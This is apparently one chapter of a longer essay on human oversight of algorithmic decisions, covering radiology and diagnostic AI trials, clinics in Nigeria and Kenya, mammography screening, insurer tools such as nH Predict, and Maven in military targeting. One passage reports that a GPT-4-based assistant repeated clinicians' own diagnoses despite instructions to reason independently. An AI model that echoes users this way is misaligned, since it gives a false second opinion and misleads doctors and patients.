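CheXpert alone was more accurate than 78 per cent of the radiologists. When the radiologists saw its predictions, they moved their estimates towards those predictions but did not become more accurate on average. The clinical history, which CheXpert lacked, reduced their error by 4 per cent. So the radiologists had useful information to add to CheXpert's predictions, but failed to combine the two.

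The average concealed gains and losses that cancelled out. The AI helped when it was confident that a condition was absent, and did harm when its prediction was uncertain. Extra information cannot make a decision maker worse off on average if she uses it correctly, so Agarwal and colleagues looked for the mistakes. They worked in odds, where a probability of 30 per cent is odds of 3 to 7. Someone who combines two pieces of evidence correctly starts from the odds implied by her own evidence and multiplies them by a factor for whatever the AI's output adds. In the model that fitted best, the radiologists departed from this rule in two respects:

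- They gave the AI's evidence much too little weight. In logarithms of the odds, its weight was 0.26 and that of their own view 0.88, where a correct reasoner would give each a weight of 1.
- They treated the AI's evidence as separate from their own, although both came largely from the same X-ray.

A hypothetical case shows how these mistakes interact. Suppose that 10 per cent of patients have a condition, and that the radiologist and the AI each put this patient's chance at 30 per cent. If both estimates are based on the same shadow in the image, the AI's adds nothing and the answer should stay at 30 per cent. If the AI's estimate is based on entirely separate evidence, the answer should rise to 62 per cent. With the estimated weights, the radiologist would say 40 per cent in both cases.

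| What the AI's 30 per cent rests on | Correct estimate | Radiologist's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| The shadow she has already seen | 30% | 40% |
| Separate evidence | 62% | 40% |

She relies on the AI too much in the first case and too little in the second, and such errors can change the patient's care. Recommendations in the experiment suggest that the typical radiologist considered a missed condition twice as bad as a false alarm, which implies ordering follow-up when the probability of the condition is above about 33 per cent. In the first case, she therefore orders follow-up for a patient she would otherwise have sent home, because she gives too much weight to an AI that looked at the same shadow she did.

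Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to avoid these errors, a hospital should give most cases to the AI alone or to a radiologist alone. They calculate that, for one group of lung conditions, radiologists should be involved in only 51 per cent of cases even if missed diagnoses are weighted very heavily, and that in most of those they should not see the AI's prediction. The evidence is too limited to support that conclusion. The radiologists were reading old cases, had little time to learn the tool, and got no feedback on their mistakes, and CheXpert is an academic model that reads only images. But the experiment undermines the assumption that good advice cannot make a doctor's decisions worse.

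### Advice that is wrong on purpose

To measure over-reliance directly, researchers have to know which advice is wrong, and the surest way to know is to plant the errors themselves. A trial in Pakistan in the summer of 2025, *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, did this with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024. The 44 doctors came from several medical institutions and had all completed a 20-hour course on using AI, which made them better prepared than most. Each worked through six invented cases and could consult the model's suggestions. For a random half of the doctors, some of those suggestions contained deliberate and clinically serious errors.

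NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 per cent of participants consulted the model. Participants exposed to the errors scored significantly lower, averaging about 73 per cent, compared with about 85 per cent for the others. The comparison group had correct advice, so some of the gap may be help that the misled doctors missed rather than harm from the errors. A third group with no AI would have separated the two effects.

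Doctors may also be more or less wary in such a trial than they are at work. *Evaluating Prediction-based Interventions with Human Decision Makers In Mind* (Raji and Liu, 2025) models how people's tendency to follow advice changes with experience. In the model, people follow advice more as they see it in a larger share of cases, and less when they notice errors or when the system flags more cases than they can handle. If so, planted errors could make doctors more wary, while a tool that errs once a month would make them less wary. An experiment that shows advice for only half of the cases could likewise understate how far people will follow it once it appears every time.

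In *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) use a randomised trial to test two ways of making doctors more cautious. The trial concerns newer models such as ChatGPT-5.1, according to its registry entry at Clinical Trials Finder. Doctors are told how accurate the model generally is, and a colour beside each case signals how much confidence its answer deserves. The colours may not help much, given the pooled finding that confidence levels made little difference.

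### Before or after the doctor's own view

A doctor who sees the AI's answer first may stop looking for others, while one who commits to her own answer first may defend it against good advice. *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (Everett, Bunning and colleagues, 2026) compared the two orders in separate arms of a trial with 70 clinicians and a customised version of GPT-4. In both arms, the AI then combined its opinion with the clinician's. According to a summary of the trial, clinicians scored 85 per cent when the AI gave its opinion first, 82 per cent when it came second, and 75 per cent with their usual reference sources.

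A three-point gap is too small in a trial of this size to settle which order is better. When the AI came second, it saw the clinician's diagnoses and often repeated them, despite instructions to reason independently. In a sample of 58 cases, all three of the clinician's initial diagnoses matched the AI's in 48 per cent of cases when the AI came second, compared with 3 per cent when it came first, according to The Brighter Side of News' *Chatbots outperform doctors in diagnosing many diseases, study finds*.

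A doctor who asks for a second opinion in this way may just get her own opinion back. If she then treats the agreement as separate evidence, as the radiologists did, she becomes more certain without having learned anything. It is safer for the doctor and the AI to each record an opinion before seeing the other's, and then compare the two. The Max Planck Society's *Human–AI collectives make the most accurate medical diagnoses* describes a study of more than 40,000 diagnoses, in which pooling the answers of people and AI systems gave better results than either group achieved alone, because they made different mistakes. But pooling by a fixed rule takes the final choice away from the individual doctor.

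Recording one's own view before seeing the AI's does not solve the problem by itself. In one version of the X-ray experiment, radiologists read every image without the AI before reading it again with its help, and the pattern of gains and losses was similar.

### Second opinions in Nigerian and Kenyan clinics

Two recent trials used real patients instead of written cases. In *Does LLM Assistance Improve Healthcare Delivery?*, Abaluck, Pless and colleagues (2026) studied community health workers with three years' training at two clinics in Kano, Nigeria. For each of 660 patient visits, a health worker wrote a care plan, received comments from a large language model (LLM), and revised the plan. A physician then examined and treated the same patient, and no treatment was based on the AI's advice. The physician later rated the original and revised plans without being told which was which.

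After receiving the advice, the health workers changed the prescription for 54 per cent of patients, the diagnosis for 41 per cent and the tests for 33 per cent. They said after 95 per cent of visits that the AI had helped them give better care. The physicians found errors in 64 per cent of the original plans, and the revised plans were not significantly better. Slightly fewer revised plans left out a needed drug, but slightly more included a useless test. Laboratory results showed that the advice led to fewer needless malaria tests but more for anaemia and urinary infections, and did not significantly increase the number of patients found to have any of the three.

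The reason is that the health workers filtered the advice poorly. The model made 3.75 recommendations per patient, and measured against the physicians' own tests and prescriptions, these were about as likely to make a plan worse as better. The health workers followed about a third of them. Although their training had warned them that the advice might be flawed, they were only slightly more likely than chance to pick the recommendations that brought their plan closer to the physician's, much like the doctor with the coin. They reported an error by the model after only 0.5 per cent of visits, though more than half agreed in the final survey that it sometimes made errors. Reporting an error meant extra paperwork, which may explain the low rate.

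Academic doctors who later read the notes on 59 selected patients judged that the advice had cut the share of plans with an error by 16 percentage points. The physicians who had met the same patients put the cut at 4 points, which could be chance. The academics may have known more about long-term risks, especially of high blood pressure. But a reviewer who sees only the notes cannot tell what the health worker failed to notice, and a language model is good at making notes complete.

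The Kenyan trial measured what happened to patients. Penda Health, a chain of clinics around Nairobi, uses a tool called AI Consult. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support* (Korom and colleagues, 2025) describes it as a safety net. Without being prompted by the clinician, it checks the electronic record in the background at key points, such as diagnosis and treatment, and raises an alert if it finds a problem. In that study, which several people from Penda co-wrote, reviewers of the records found 16 per cent fewer diagnostic errors and 13 per cent fewer treatment errors among clinicians with the tool.

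*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) reports a later randomised trial at 16 Penda clinics. The researchers gave AI Consult, running on GPT-4o, to 52 clinical officers, who provide much of Kenya's primary care after a three-year diploma, and withheld it from 51 others. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2 per cent of patients in the AI group and 2.0 per cent in the other. The officers were unevenly spread across clinics, and after adjustment for clinic and officer, the odds of failure were 23 per cent lower with the AI, with an uncertainty range from 45 per cent lower to 8 per cent higher. The trial therefore rules out a large benefit or harm, but not a modest benefit. As in Nigeria, the written record improved more clearly, with expert reviewers more likely to find the recorded diagnosis and treatment plan appropriate.

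Individual patients can still gain a lot. Michigan Public (2026) describes a clinical officer named Njeri who referred a child to a specialist after the tool's check. The specialist confirmed the diagnosis, and the child may need surgery. Without the tool, Njeri said, "that child would have just gone home."

In Kenya, the more visible problem was that officers relied too little on the tool. A panel of experts reviewed 1,000 of its red alerts, the most serious kind, and rated the advice definitely or mostly safe and appropriate in 92 per cent of cases and unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4 per cent. The officers followed the advice fully in 195 cases, partly in 573 and not at all in 232. The panel considered their response justified in only 284 cases. Even if all 232 rejections were unjustified, most of the 716 unjustified responses, at least 484, came from officers who had followed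 some or all of the advice. A count of overrides would miss these cases.

Like the academics in Kano, the panel judged from records, so it could not see when a patient had refused a test or could not pay for it. The officers also faced no penalty for ignoring the tool and no reward for using it, unlike staff whose employer or insurer expects them to follow an algorithm.

### Letting the AI allocate the readings

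A hospital can also use AI without asking a doctor to reconcile two opinions. In Swedish breast screening, two radiologists normally read every mammogram. The MASAI trial randomly assigned about 106,000 women to two groups in 2021 and 2022. In one group, an AI scored each scan from 1 to 10 for cancer risk. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to AusDoc's *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows*. The AI also marked suspicious areas, but radiologists still decided whom to call back.

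The division of labour cut the number of readings by 44 per cent, Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports. That is close to the 45 per cent expected if one scan in ten scores 10, since 100 women would then need 110 readings instead of 200. The final results concern interval cancers, which screening missed and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years. ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the counts.

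| | With AI | Two radiologists, no AI |
|---|---|---|
| Women | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of all these cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positives | 1.5% | 1.4% |

In *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, Gommers, Hernström and colleagues showed that the AI-supported method was not worse by more than 20 per cent, which was what the trial was designed to test. News reports said that AI had cut interval cancers by 12 per cent, but the difference of 82 against 93 could easily be chance (p = 0.41). The rise in the share of cancers found at screening is statistically firmer (p = 0.031).

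That rise also needs careful interpretation. Screening with AI found 76 more cancers, but only 11 fewer appeared in the following two years. Some of the extra cancers would probably have been found at the next screening, and some might never have caused harm. Both kinds raise the share of cancers found at screening, but women benefit only if dangerous cancers are treated earlier. Later screening rounds should show how many of each kind there were. The trial also took place in one country, with one AI system, one type of machine and fairly experienced radiologists.

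Even so, nearly halving the work without missing more cancers is a better result than most trials of advice have produced. It fits Vaccaro and colleagues' suggestion that AI should do only the part of the task at which it is clearly better. They found only three experiments that divided the task this way, too few for a firm conclusion. MASAI does not isolate the effect of dividing the task either, because the radiologists also had the AI's marks on the image.

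Although the AI never decided that a woman was healthy, authority still shifted, because its score determined whether a second radiologist would read her scan. Scans scored 9 or below had only one reader, so if that reader missed a tumour, no second radiologist would be there to catch it. Whoever set the cutoff between 9 and 10 chose how many women would depend on a single reader.

### Losing the skill to disagree

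A doctor who reads images without a second doctor needs to be good at it, and regular help from AI may make her worse. The best-known evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to spot adenomas at the end of 2021. After that, whether a doctor had the AI depended on the date of the examination. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before it was introduced with those done without it in the three months after.

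Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4 per cent of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4 per cent after (145 of 648). This fall of 6 percentage points is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The study had no comparison centres without AI, so it cannot show that the AI caused the change. Other things that changed over those months, such as the mix of patients or the number of examinations a doctor had to fit into a day, could have contributed. The study also cannot show that the doctors lost a skill. Someone used to seeing a box around each growth may search less carefully without one, and that habit might disappear in a week. The study did not follow the doctors long enough to find out, and it provides no evidence about trainees who have never worked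 without the AI.

If the effect is real, it makes the right to override less useful, because a doctor can correct an AI only when she notices something it missed. The next table shows the example from the start of this section with the doctor's own accuracy reduced from 75 to 65 per cent and the AI's still at 85.

| Out of 100 patients | In practice | Out of practice |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor right, AI wrong | 10 | 4 |
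| AI right, doctor wrong | 20 | 24 |
| Both wrong | 5 | 11 |
| Best they could do together | 95 | 89 |
| Disagreements she must settle correctly to beat the AI | More than 67% | More than 86% |

The doctor still has the final say, but she now has fewer good reasons to override the AI, and each override is more likely to be a mistake. A hospital that tracked its results might reasonably discourage overrides, which would give her still less practice. She and the AI are also both wrong about more than twice as many patients as before, with no disagreement to draw attention to those cases. Hospitals could slow this down by having doctors do some examinations without the AI, but those patients would go without its help.

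### A device, or advice a doctor can check

American law makes much of the doctor's ability to check. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices, including software. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts decision-support software that meets four conditions:

- It does not analyse medical images or signals.
- It works with medical information, such as a patient's record or a clinical guideline.
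- It supports a health professional's decisions or makes recommendations to her.
- It lets her independently review the basis for its recommendations, so that she need not rely primarily on them.

Software that reads X-rays or mammograms fails the first condition, so the FDA treats it as a device no matter how well it explains its results. A program that reads a patient's notes and suggests treatments to a doctor may be exempt. An AI that renews prescriptions itself is not exempt, because it isn't advising anyone.

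For the last condition, the FDA expects developers to explain in plain language what data the software uses, how it reaches its recommendations and how they tested it. The doctor should also see which facts about her patient the software used and which were missing. Software for urgent decisions generally fails this condition, because she would have no time to review that information.

The condition requires only that a doctor be able to check the advice, not that she does check it or that checking helps. The health workers in Kano could read every comment and decline any of them, but they still chose little better than chance. A developer can therefore meet the condition with a tool whose users rarely catch its mistakes.

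Under the FDA's 2022 guidance, software that gave one specific diagnosis or treatment, instead of a list of options, counted as a medical device. In January 2026 the FDA revised that guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, and said it does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other conditions. The law has not changed, so the FDA can withdraw this policy.

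The change makes sense for a patient whose infection only one drug can treat, since listing two worse drugs would help nobody. But the developer is the first to decide whether only one option is appropriate. In the chest-pain example, the right action depended on the weight given to a single harm, so two developers who chose different weights could each honestly call a different option the only sensible one. That case is too urgent for the exemption, but slower decisions about surgery or long-term drugs involve the same kind of weighing. A doctor who weighs the harms differently can pick another option from a list, but if the program gives her a single recommendation, she first has to notice that the developer has ruled one out.

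## When disagreeing with the system is costly: health insurance

A clinical officer in Nairobi could ignore a red alert without penalty. A health insurer's employee who overrides a system's recommendation may miss a target, or have to fill in a form or explain herself to a manager. If these consequences are unpleasant enough, she will follow a recommendation she believes is wrong, and the recommendation becomes the decision even though the rules let her override it.

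Suppose she puts the chance that she is right and the system is wrong at *q*. Being right is worth *B* to her, which covers both her concern for the patient and any credit she gets. Departing from the system costs her *C* whether she is right or not. She overrides only if

*qB* > *C*,

so she has to be more than *C*/*B* sure of herself.

In an invented example, an insurer's software projects a discharge date for each of 1,000 patients in nursing facilities, and a coordinator may extend any stay. Her estimates of the chance that a patient needs longer are accurate and spread evenly from 0 to 100 per cent, so 500 patients do need longer. If *B* is 10, the results depend on *C* as follows.

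| What an extension costs her | *C* | How sure she must be | Stays she extends | Extensions the patient needed | Patients who needed longer but did not get it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A line in the file | 1 | Over 10% | 900 | 55% | 5 |
| Also a long form | 3 | Over 30% | 700 | 65% | 45 |
| Also a mark against her target | 7 | Over 70% | 300 | 85% | 245 |
| Also a risk of dismissal | 11 | She never overrides | 0 | – | 500 |

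The insurer has a reason to make extensions somewhat costly, because in the first row it pays for 405 unnecessary ones. But as *C* rises from 1 to 7, the number of patients sent home too early rises from 5 to 245. A manager who looks only at the overrides will miss this, because overrides become rarer and a larger share of them turn out to be right, which looks like good software and careful staff.

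Time limits also raise *C*, because spending longer on one file leaves her less time for the next. Blame, by contrast, matters only if the override turns out badly, as it did for the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model. If a wrong extension brings an added penalty of *L*, she overrides only if *qB* > *C* + (1 − *q*)*L*. With *C* at 1 and *L* at 10, she has to be 55 per cent sure, compared with 10 per cent without the penalty.

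### From a predicted stay to a review date

The best-documented dispute over such pressure concerns UnitedHealth, an American insurer. Medicare, the public insurance programme for Americans aged 65 and over and some younger people with disabilities, lets members get their benefits through private plans, called Medicare Advantage. Many members go from hospital to a skilled nursing facility for rehabilitation, and Medicare covers the stay only while they need skilled care every day. In July 2019 naviHealth, a company UnitedHealth bought the following year, began reviewing these stays for UnitedHealth's plans with a tool called nH Predict.

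The tool compares a new patient with a database of about six million others, according to *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn't New. Here's Where It Actually Stands* (2026) by Wendell Potter, a former Cigna executive who now campaigns against the industry's practices. UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) lists what the tool's estimates cover: the patient's length of stay, likely physical progress, intensity of therapy, risk of a return to hospital, help needed at home and where similar patients went next.

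According to the same memorandum, the company's care coordinators, who include nurses and physiotherapists, use these estimates to plan for a patient's expected discharge, for example by arranging home care or ordering safety equipment. They also use the tool to help choose when to check whether the patient still qualifies for coverage. On that date, the coordinator collects the facility's records and either authorises more days or refers the case to a medical director, who is a doctor. Coordinators may approve coverage but not deny it. NaviHealth has about 2,000 coordinators and 122 medical directors.

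UnitedHealth acknowledges that the prediction helps determine when a patient's coverage comes up for review, but says coordinators set the schedule using their own clinical judgment. It denies that the prediction affects the outcome, saying that only medical directors refuse coverage and that they apply Medicare's criteria to each patient without relying on the tool. A spokesperson for Optum, the UnitedHealth division that includes naviHealth, called the tool "a guide" for providers and families and said the lawsuit over it has no merit, as *Judge denies UnitedHealth’s bid to limit discovery in AI coverage denial case* in Becker’s reports.

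Reporters at the health news site STAT described an arrangement closer to the third row of the table. According to internal documents they obtained, naviHealth set a target for 2023 of keeping rehabilitation stays within 1 per cent of the days the algorithm projected, and staff who missed it risked discipline. If a coordinator had 50 patients with projected stays of 20 days each, 1 per cent would be 10 days in total. One patient who needed two more weeks would exceed that allowance unless others left early.

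If that account is right, a coordinator in doubt would do best to refer the case to a doctor instead of authorising more days herself. Every denial would still carry a doctor's name, as UnitedHealth says it does, but the target would have influenced which patients' cases reached a doctor and how soon. There is less public evidence on whether the doctors were under similar pressure.

According to the US District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026), a US Senate report of October 2024 found that UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after hospital more than doubled once it began using the company naviHealth and its software, nH Predict. It started using them in the same month, so the increase may have come from stricter reviewers, the tool or both.

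### A lawsuit about who decided

Gene Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealth paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died. His estate is the lead plaintiff in a proposed class action, filed in November 2023, which alleges that UnitedHealth used nH Predict in place of doctors to refuse coverage.

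In February 2025 Judge John Tunheim dismissed most of the claims because federal Medicare law overrides them, but two contract claims survived. UnitedHealth promised in its plan documents that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" make the decisions. The question is whether it kept that promise, so the case is unusually direct about who has the authority to decide. In *Plaintiffs’ Memorandum of Law in Opposition to Defendants’ Motion* (2026), the plaintiffs argue that members paid too much for their insurance because the price included a human review they did not get. On that theory, a member could have a claim even if the refusal was medically correct.

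In March 2026 the magistrate judge, Shannon Elkins, ordered UnitedHealth to hand over documents on the purpose of nH Predict, including whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce any savings it projected from buying naviHealth and records on the evaluation, pay and discipline of care coordinators and medical directors. These records could show how large *C* was. The company does not have to hand over the source code or the underlying data. Elkins did not rule on whether the tool decides coverage.

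No court had answered that question by late 2026. On 1 September, Elkins's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth add a defence based on the rule that customers generally cannot sue over prices filed with a regulator. Under Elkins's *Order Amending Pretrial Scheduling Order* (2026), the plaintiffs have until 31 December to ask for class-action status, and the case should be ready for trial around December 2027. Georgetown Law lists a further scheduling order from 18 September, so these dates may have changed. Humana, another naviHealth customer, faces a similar suit.

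### Why reversals do not give the error rate

News reports and social media posts often say that nH Predict has a 90 per cent error rate. The figure comes from the complaint, which alleges that patients who appealed against these denials won about 90 per cent of the time, but that only about 0.2 per cent appealed. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals. Nobody has re-examined the other 9,980, so the share of wrong denials could be anywhere from 0.18 per cent, if all of those were correct, to 99.98 per cent, if all were wrong.

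The figures for Medicare Advantage as a whole are less extreme but show the same problem. In 2023 the plans refused 3.2 million requests for prior authorisation, an insurer's approval before treatment. Potter reports that patients or their doctors appealed against about 12 per cent of the refusals and won more than 80 per cent of those appeals. Of every 100 refusals, then, about 10 were reversed on appeal and about 88 were never challenged.

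People with strong cases are probably more likely to appeal, which would make the reversal rate higher than the true error rate. But some patients with strong cases may be too ill to appeal, or may not know that they can. A reversal also does not necessarily mean that the first reviewer made a mistake, because the appeal may include records the reviewer never saw. The reversal rate also does not measure the accuracy of nH Predict, which estimates a number of days and does not assess whether a patient meets Medicare's criteria.

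A better method is to re-examine a random sample of denials, whether or not anyone appealed. The inspector general of the US health department did this for Medicare Advantage denials from one week in June 2019. It reported in 2022 that 13 per cent of the denied prior authorisation requests had met Medicare's coverage rules. That is far below 80 per cent, but at that rate 3.2 million denials in a year would include more than 400,000 wrong ones.

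### Signing in batches at Cigna

The alleged pressure at UnitedHealth came from a target, whereas at Cigna, another large insurer, disagreeing with the software would mainly have taken more time. ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, reported in March 2023 on a Cigna system called PxDx. The system checked the diagnosis on each claim against a list of those for which Cigna would cover the test or treatment. It set aside the mismatches, and a company doctor then signed the refusals in batches. Internal documents showed that Cigna's doctors had refused more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, at an average of 1.2 seconds each.

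That comes to about 100 hours of work. Spending ten minutes on each file would have taken 50,000 hours, so a doctor who insisted on reading every file could not have kept up.

Cigna replied that PxDx is simple sorting software and involves no AI. It said it used the system for common, low-cost procedures, to pay doctors faster, and reviewed the claims after treatment, so nobody was denied care. A patient can still be left with the bill. The reply also leaves the doctors' role unclear. Their signatures add nothing if checking a claim against a list is pure execution, and 1.2 seconds is not enough if a refusal requires medical judgment about the patient. Patients have sued, and *Scheduling Order* (2026) gives Cigna until 23 December 2026 to oppose their request for class-action status.

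### Rules about the patient in front of the reviewer

Since January 2024, a federal rule has required Medicare Advantage plans to base decisions about medical necessity on the individual patient's circumstances, including her medical history, her doctor's recommendations and the clinical notes. In February 2024, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, explained that a plan may use an algorithm to predict how long a patient will stay in a facility, but must reassess the patient before ending coverage and may not rely on the prediction alone.

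California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, allows only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional to deny, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity. An insurer's AI tool must take account of the patient's own clinical circumstances and may not rely solely on data about groups. Because federal law overrides most state rules on Medicare Advantage, SB 1120 mainly helps Californians with other kinds of private insurance.

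Both rules govern who may refuse care and on what evidence, but neither limits the targets an insurer can set for its staff. An insurer could have a doctor read every file and still penalise coordinators whose patients stay longer than predicted. To reduce this pressure, a regulator could bar insurers from judging staff by how closely they match a prediction. It could also require the same paperwork for ending a stay on the predicted date as for extending it, so that neither is easier.

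### Medicare's own trial

Traditional Medicare, which the government runs directly, has seldom required prior authorisation. On 1 January 2026 CMS began to require it for more procedures in Arizona, New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas and Washington, under a pilot called WISeR (Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction). The procedures include steroid injections for back pain, nerve stimulators and skin substitutes. Yaver (2026) criticises the pilot in *Fraud Prevention or Administrative Burden*, but acknowledges the argument for it, which is that traditional Medicare pays doctors for each service and so gives them a reason to order too many.

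Six private technology companies use AI to help review the requests. Their pay depends on what Congress's auditors call "requests that did not result in a paid claim" (quoted in Hanson, 2026, *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings*). As safeguards, a human clinician must review every denial, and the company loses its payment for a case if the patient wins on appeal.

The second safeguard is weak if few people appeal. If denials were appealed and reversed at the same rates as in Medicare Advantage, a company would lose its payment on only about one in ten. On those denials, it would still earn no less than if it had approved the request, apart from the cost of the review and any trouble with CMS. The company would have little financial reason to welcome overrides from the clinicians who check its denials.

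CMS has caused some of that trouble. Hanson reports that between January and March it wrote to four of the six companies about backlogs, missing paperwork and questionable patterns of denials. *Medicare's AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) reports complaints from doctors and patients about errors and red tape. The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for the programme's records and published about 1,000 pages of them. The records show widespread delays and reports of harm to patients, according to *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment* (Cohen, 2026). Complaints and warning letters show that such problems occurred, but not how common they were.

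The first study of WISeR's effects, by Neprash and Barnett, appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in October 2026. *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care* (Levin-Scherz, 2026) summarises the results for the first six months. Relative to other states, spinal steroid injections fell by about 15 per cent and the other targeted services by about 20 per cent. Services outside the programme did not change significantly, so a general decline in medical care is an unlikely explanation.

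The University of Minnesota's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot test led to an immediate drop in use* points out that the study cannot show whether patients needed the care they went without. Some of the drop may also come from requests doctors never made. A doctor who must spend half an hour on paperwork for an injection faces the same kind of inequality as the insurance employee, and may decide that asking isn't worth it. The results also don't show what the AI contributed, because the comparison states had no equivalent new reviews. To find that out, CMS would have to compare these companies with reviewers who apply the same criteria without AI.

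## Speed and volume in military targeting

Unlike an insurer's refusal, which a patient can appeal, an air strike cannot be reversed. Armed forces now use software to find and propose targets, sometimes faster than people can check them. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, they struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours and 13,000 within a month. They used the Maven Smart System, a program made by the American company Palantir that combines intelligence, planning and command. Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes in Iran, according to *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026). In March 2026 the Pentagon made Maven a "program of record", a status meant to secure its funding.

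### From surveillance to strike

Just Security's *When Intelligence Fails* lists the six phases of targeting in American doctrine: setting objectives, developing targets, analysing which weapons would work, deciding, planning and carrying out the mission, and assessing the result. Most of the software is used before the decision. The table splits the process into finer steps.

| Step | Question | Part played by software |
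|---|---|---|
| Surveillance | What is out there? | Stores images, radar signals and communications |
| Detection | Is this shape a truck, a launcher or a person? | Maven marks objects in images and video |
| Merging | Do these signals belong to the same thing? | Maven combines them in one picture |
| Nomination | Is this place or person a lawful target? | Maven suggests places; Israel's Lavender reportedly scored people |
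| Ranking and matching | Which target first, and with which weapon? | Maven ranks options and proposes units, routes and munitions |
| Approval | Should the strike go ahead? | None in principle; a commander decides, with legal advice |
| Assessment | What did the strike hit? | Supplies new images |

In Iran, Maven merged data from radar, satellites, drones and electronic communications, then identified which friendly unit was best placed to hit each target. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, described these functions in March. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) says that Maven also uses large language models such as Anthropic's Claude to scan and summarise documents, and that it can suggest targets itself. Planning that took hours or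 days now takes minutes.

Detection is the oldest of these functions. According to *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), the Pentagon introduced Maven's computer vision, which recognises objects in images, to Iraq, Syria and Somalia in December 2017. Airwars notes that CENTCOM, which runs American military operations in the Middle East, did not publicly link the software to particular strikes until February 2024.

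One of Shabibi's cases shows how detection alone can shift authority. In 2019 American special forces were raiding the Syrian compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, with most of their surveillance trained on it. Maven detected a vehicle that the human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it. The commander made the decision, but faced it only because the software had detected the vehicle. According to Shabibi, the three men inside were farm labourers on their way home from work. Two died, and the third, Barakat, lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim.

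Air Force Times reports that, according to Pentagon data from 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in bad weather or poor visibility. Current versions may do much better, but even a perfect detector would only identify a vehicle as a truck, and the commander also needs to know whether it carries fighters or farm workers.

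### Eighty-six seconds per target

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. A lone reviewer would have no longer than that for each target, but a headquarters can have many people checking at once. The number it needs on duty is

targets per day × hours of checking per target ÷ 24.

If a proper check takes two hours, checking 1,000 targets in a day takes 2,000 hours of work, or 250 people working eight-hour shifts.

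| Checking time per target | Hours of work for 1,000 targets | People on duty at any moment | Staff in eight-hour shifts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 167 | 7 | 21 |
| 30 minutes | 500 | 21 | 63 |
| 2 hours | 2,000 | 83 | 250 |
| 8 hours | 8,000 | 333 | 1,000 |

The average of 86 seconds per target therefore does not prove that anyone approved a target in 86 seconds. Many of the targets were also not new. Albergotti's sources describe a list of fixed targets that the US has compiled over decades and military lawyers examine. Reviewers normally recheck each target in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If 900 of the 1,000 targets need only a ten-minute update and the other 100 need two hours, the work falls to 350 hours, or about 15 people on duty at any one time.

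That saving depends on the earlier check still being right. Newswav's *Old intelligence and AI?* reports that some of the intelligence on the targets was years old, and that officials added hundreds of locations to the list in the weeks before the war.

Whoever sets the pace of strikes also limits how thoroughly each target can be checked. A headquarters with 40 qualified people on duty at all times has 960 hours a day for checking, enough to spend two hours each on 480 targets or about 58 minutes each on 1,000. A commander who doubles the number of strikes without adding staff halves the time available to check each target, even if the written procedure stays the same.

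As strikes increase, more mistakes also get through. If 1 per cent of targets are wrong, a force makes one mistake in 100 strikes and ten in 1,000. Software that halved the error rate would still double the mistaken strikes if it allowed four times as many strikes. More strikes may also achieve less than commanders expect. Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that militaries use these systems mainly to generate as many valuable targets as possible, and that leaders have confused speed and scale with victory.

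### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least one American missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Teachers had begun calling parents to collect their children because of the attacks on Tehran. Just Security describes three missiles striking in quick succession, though the Associated Press could not establish how many hit the school itself.

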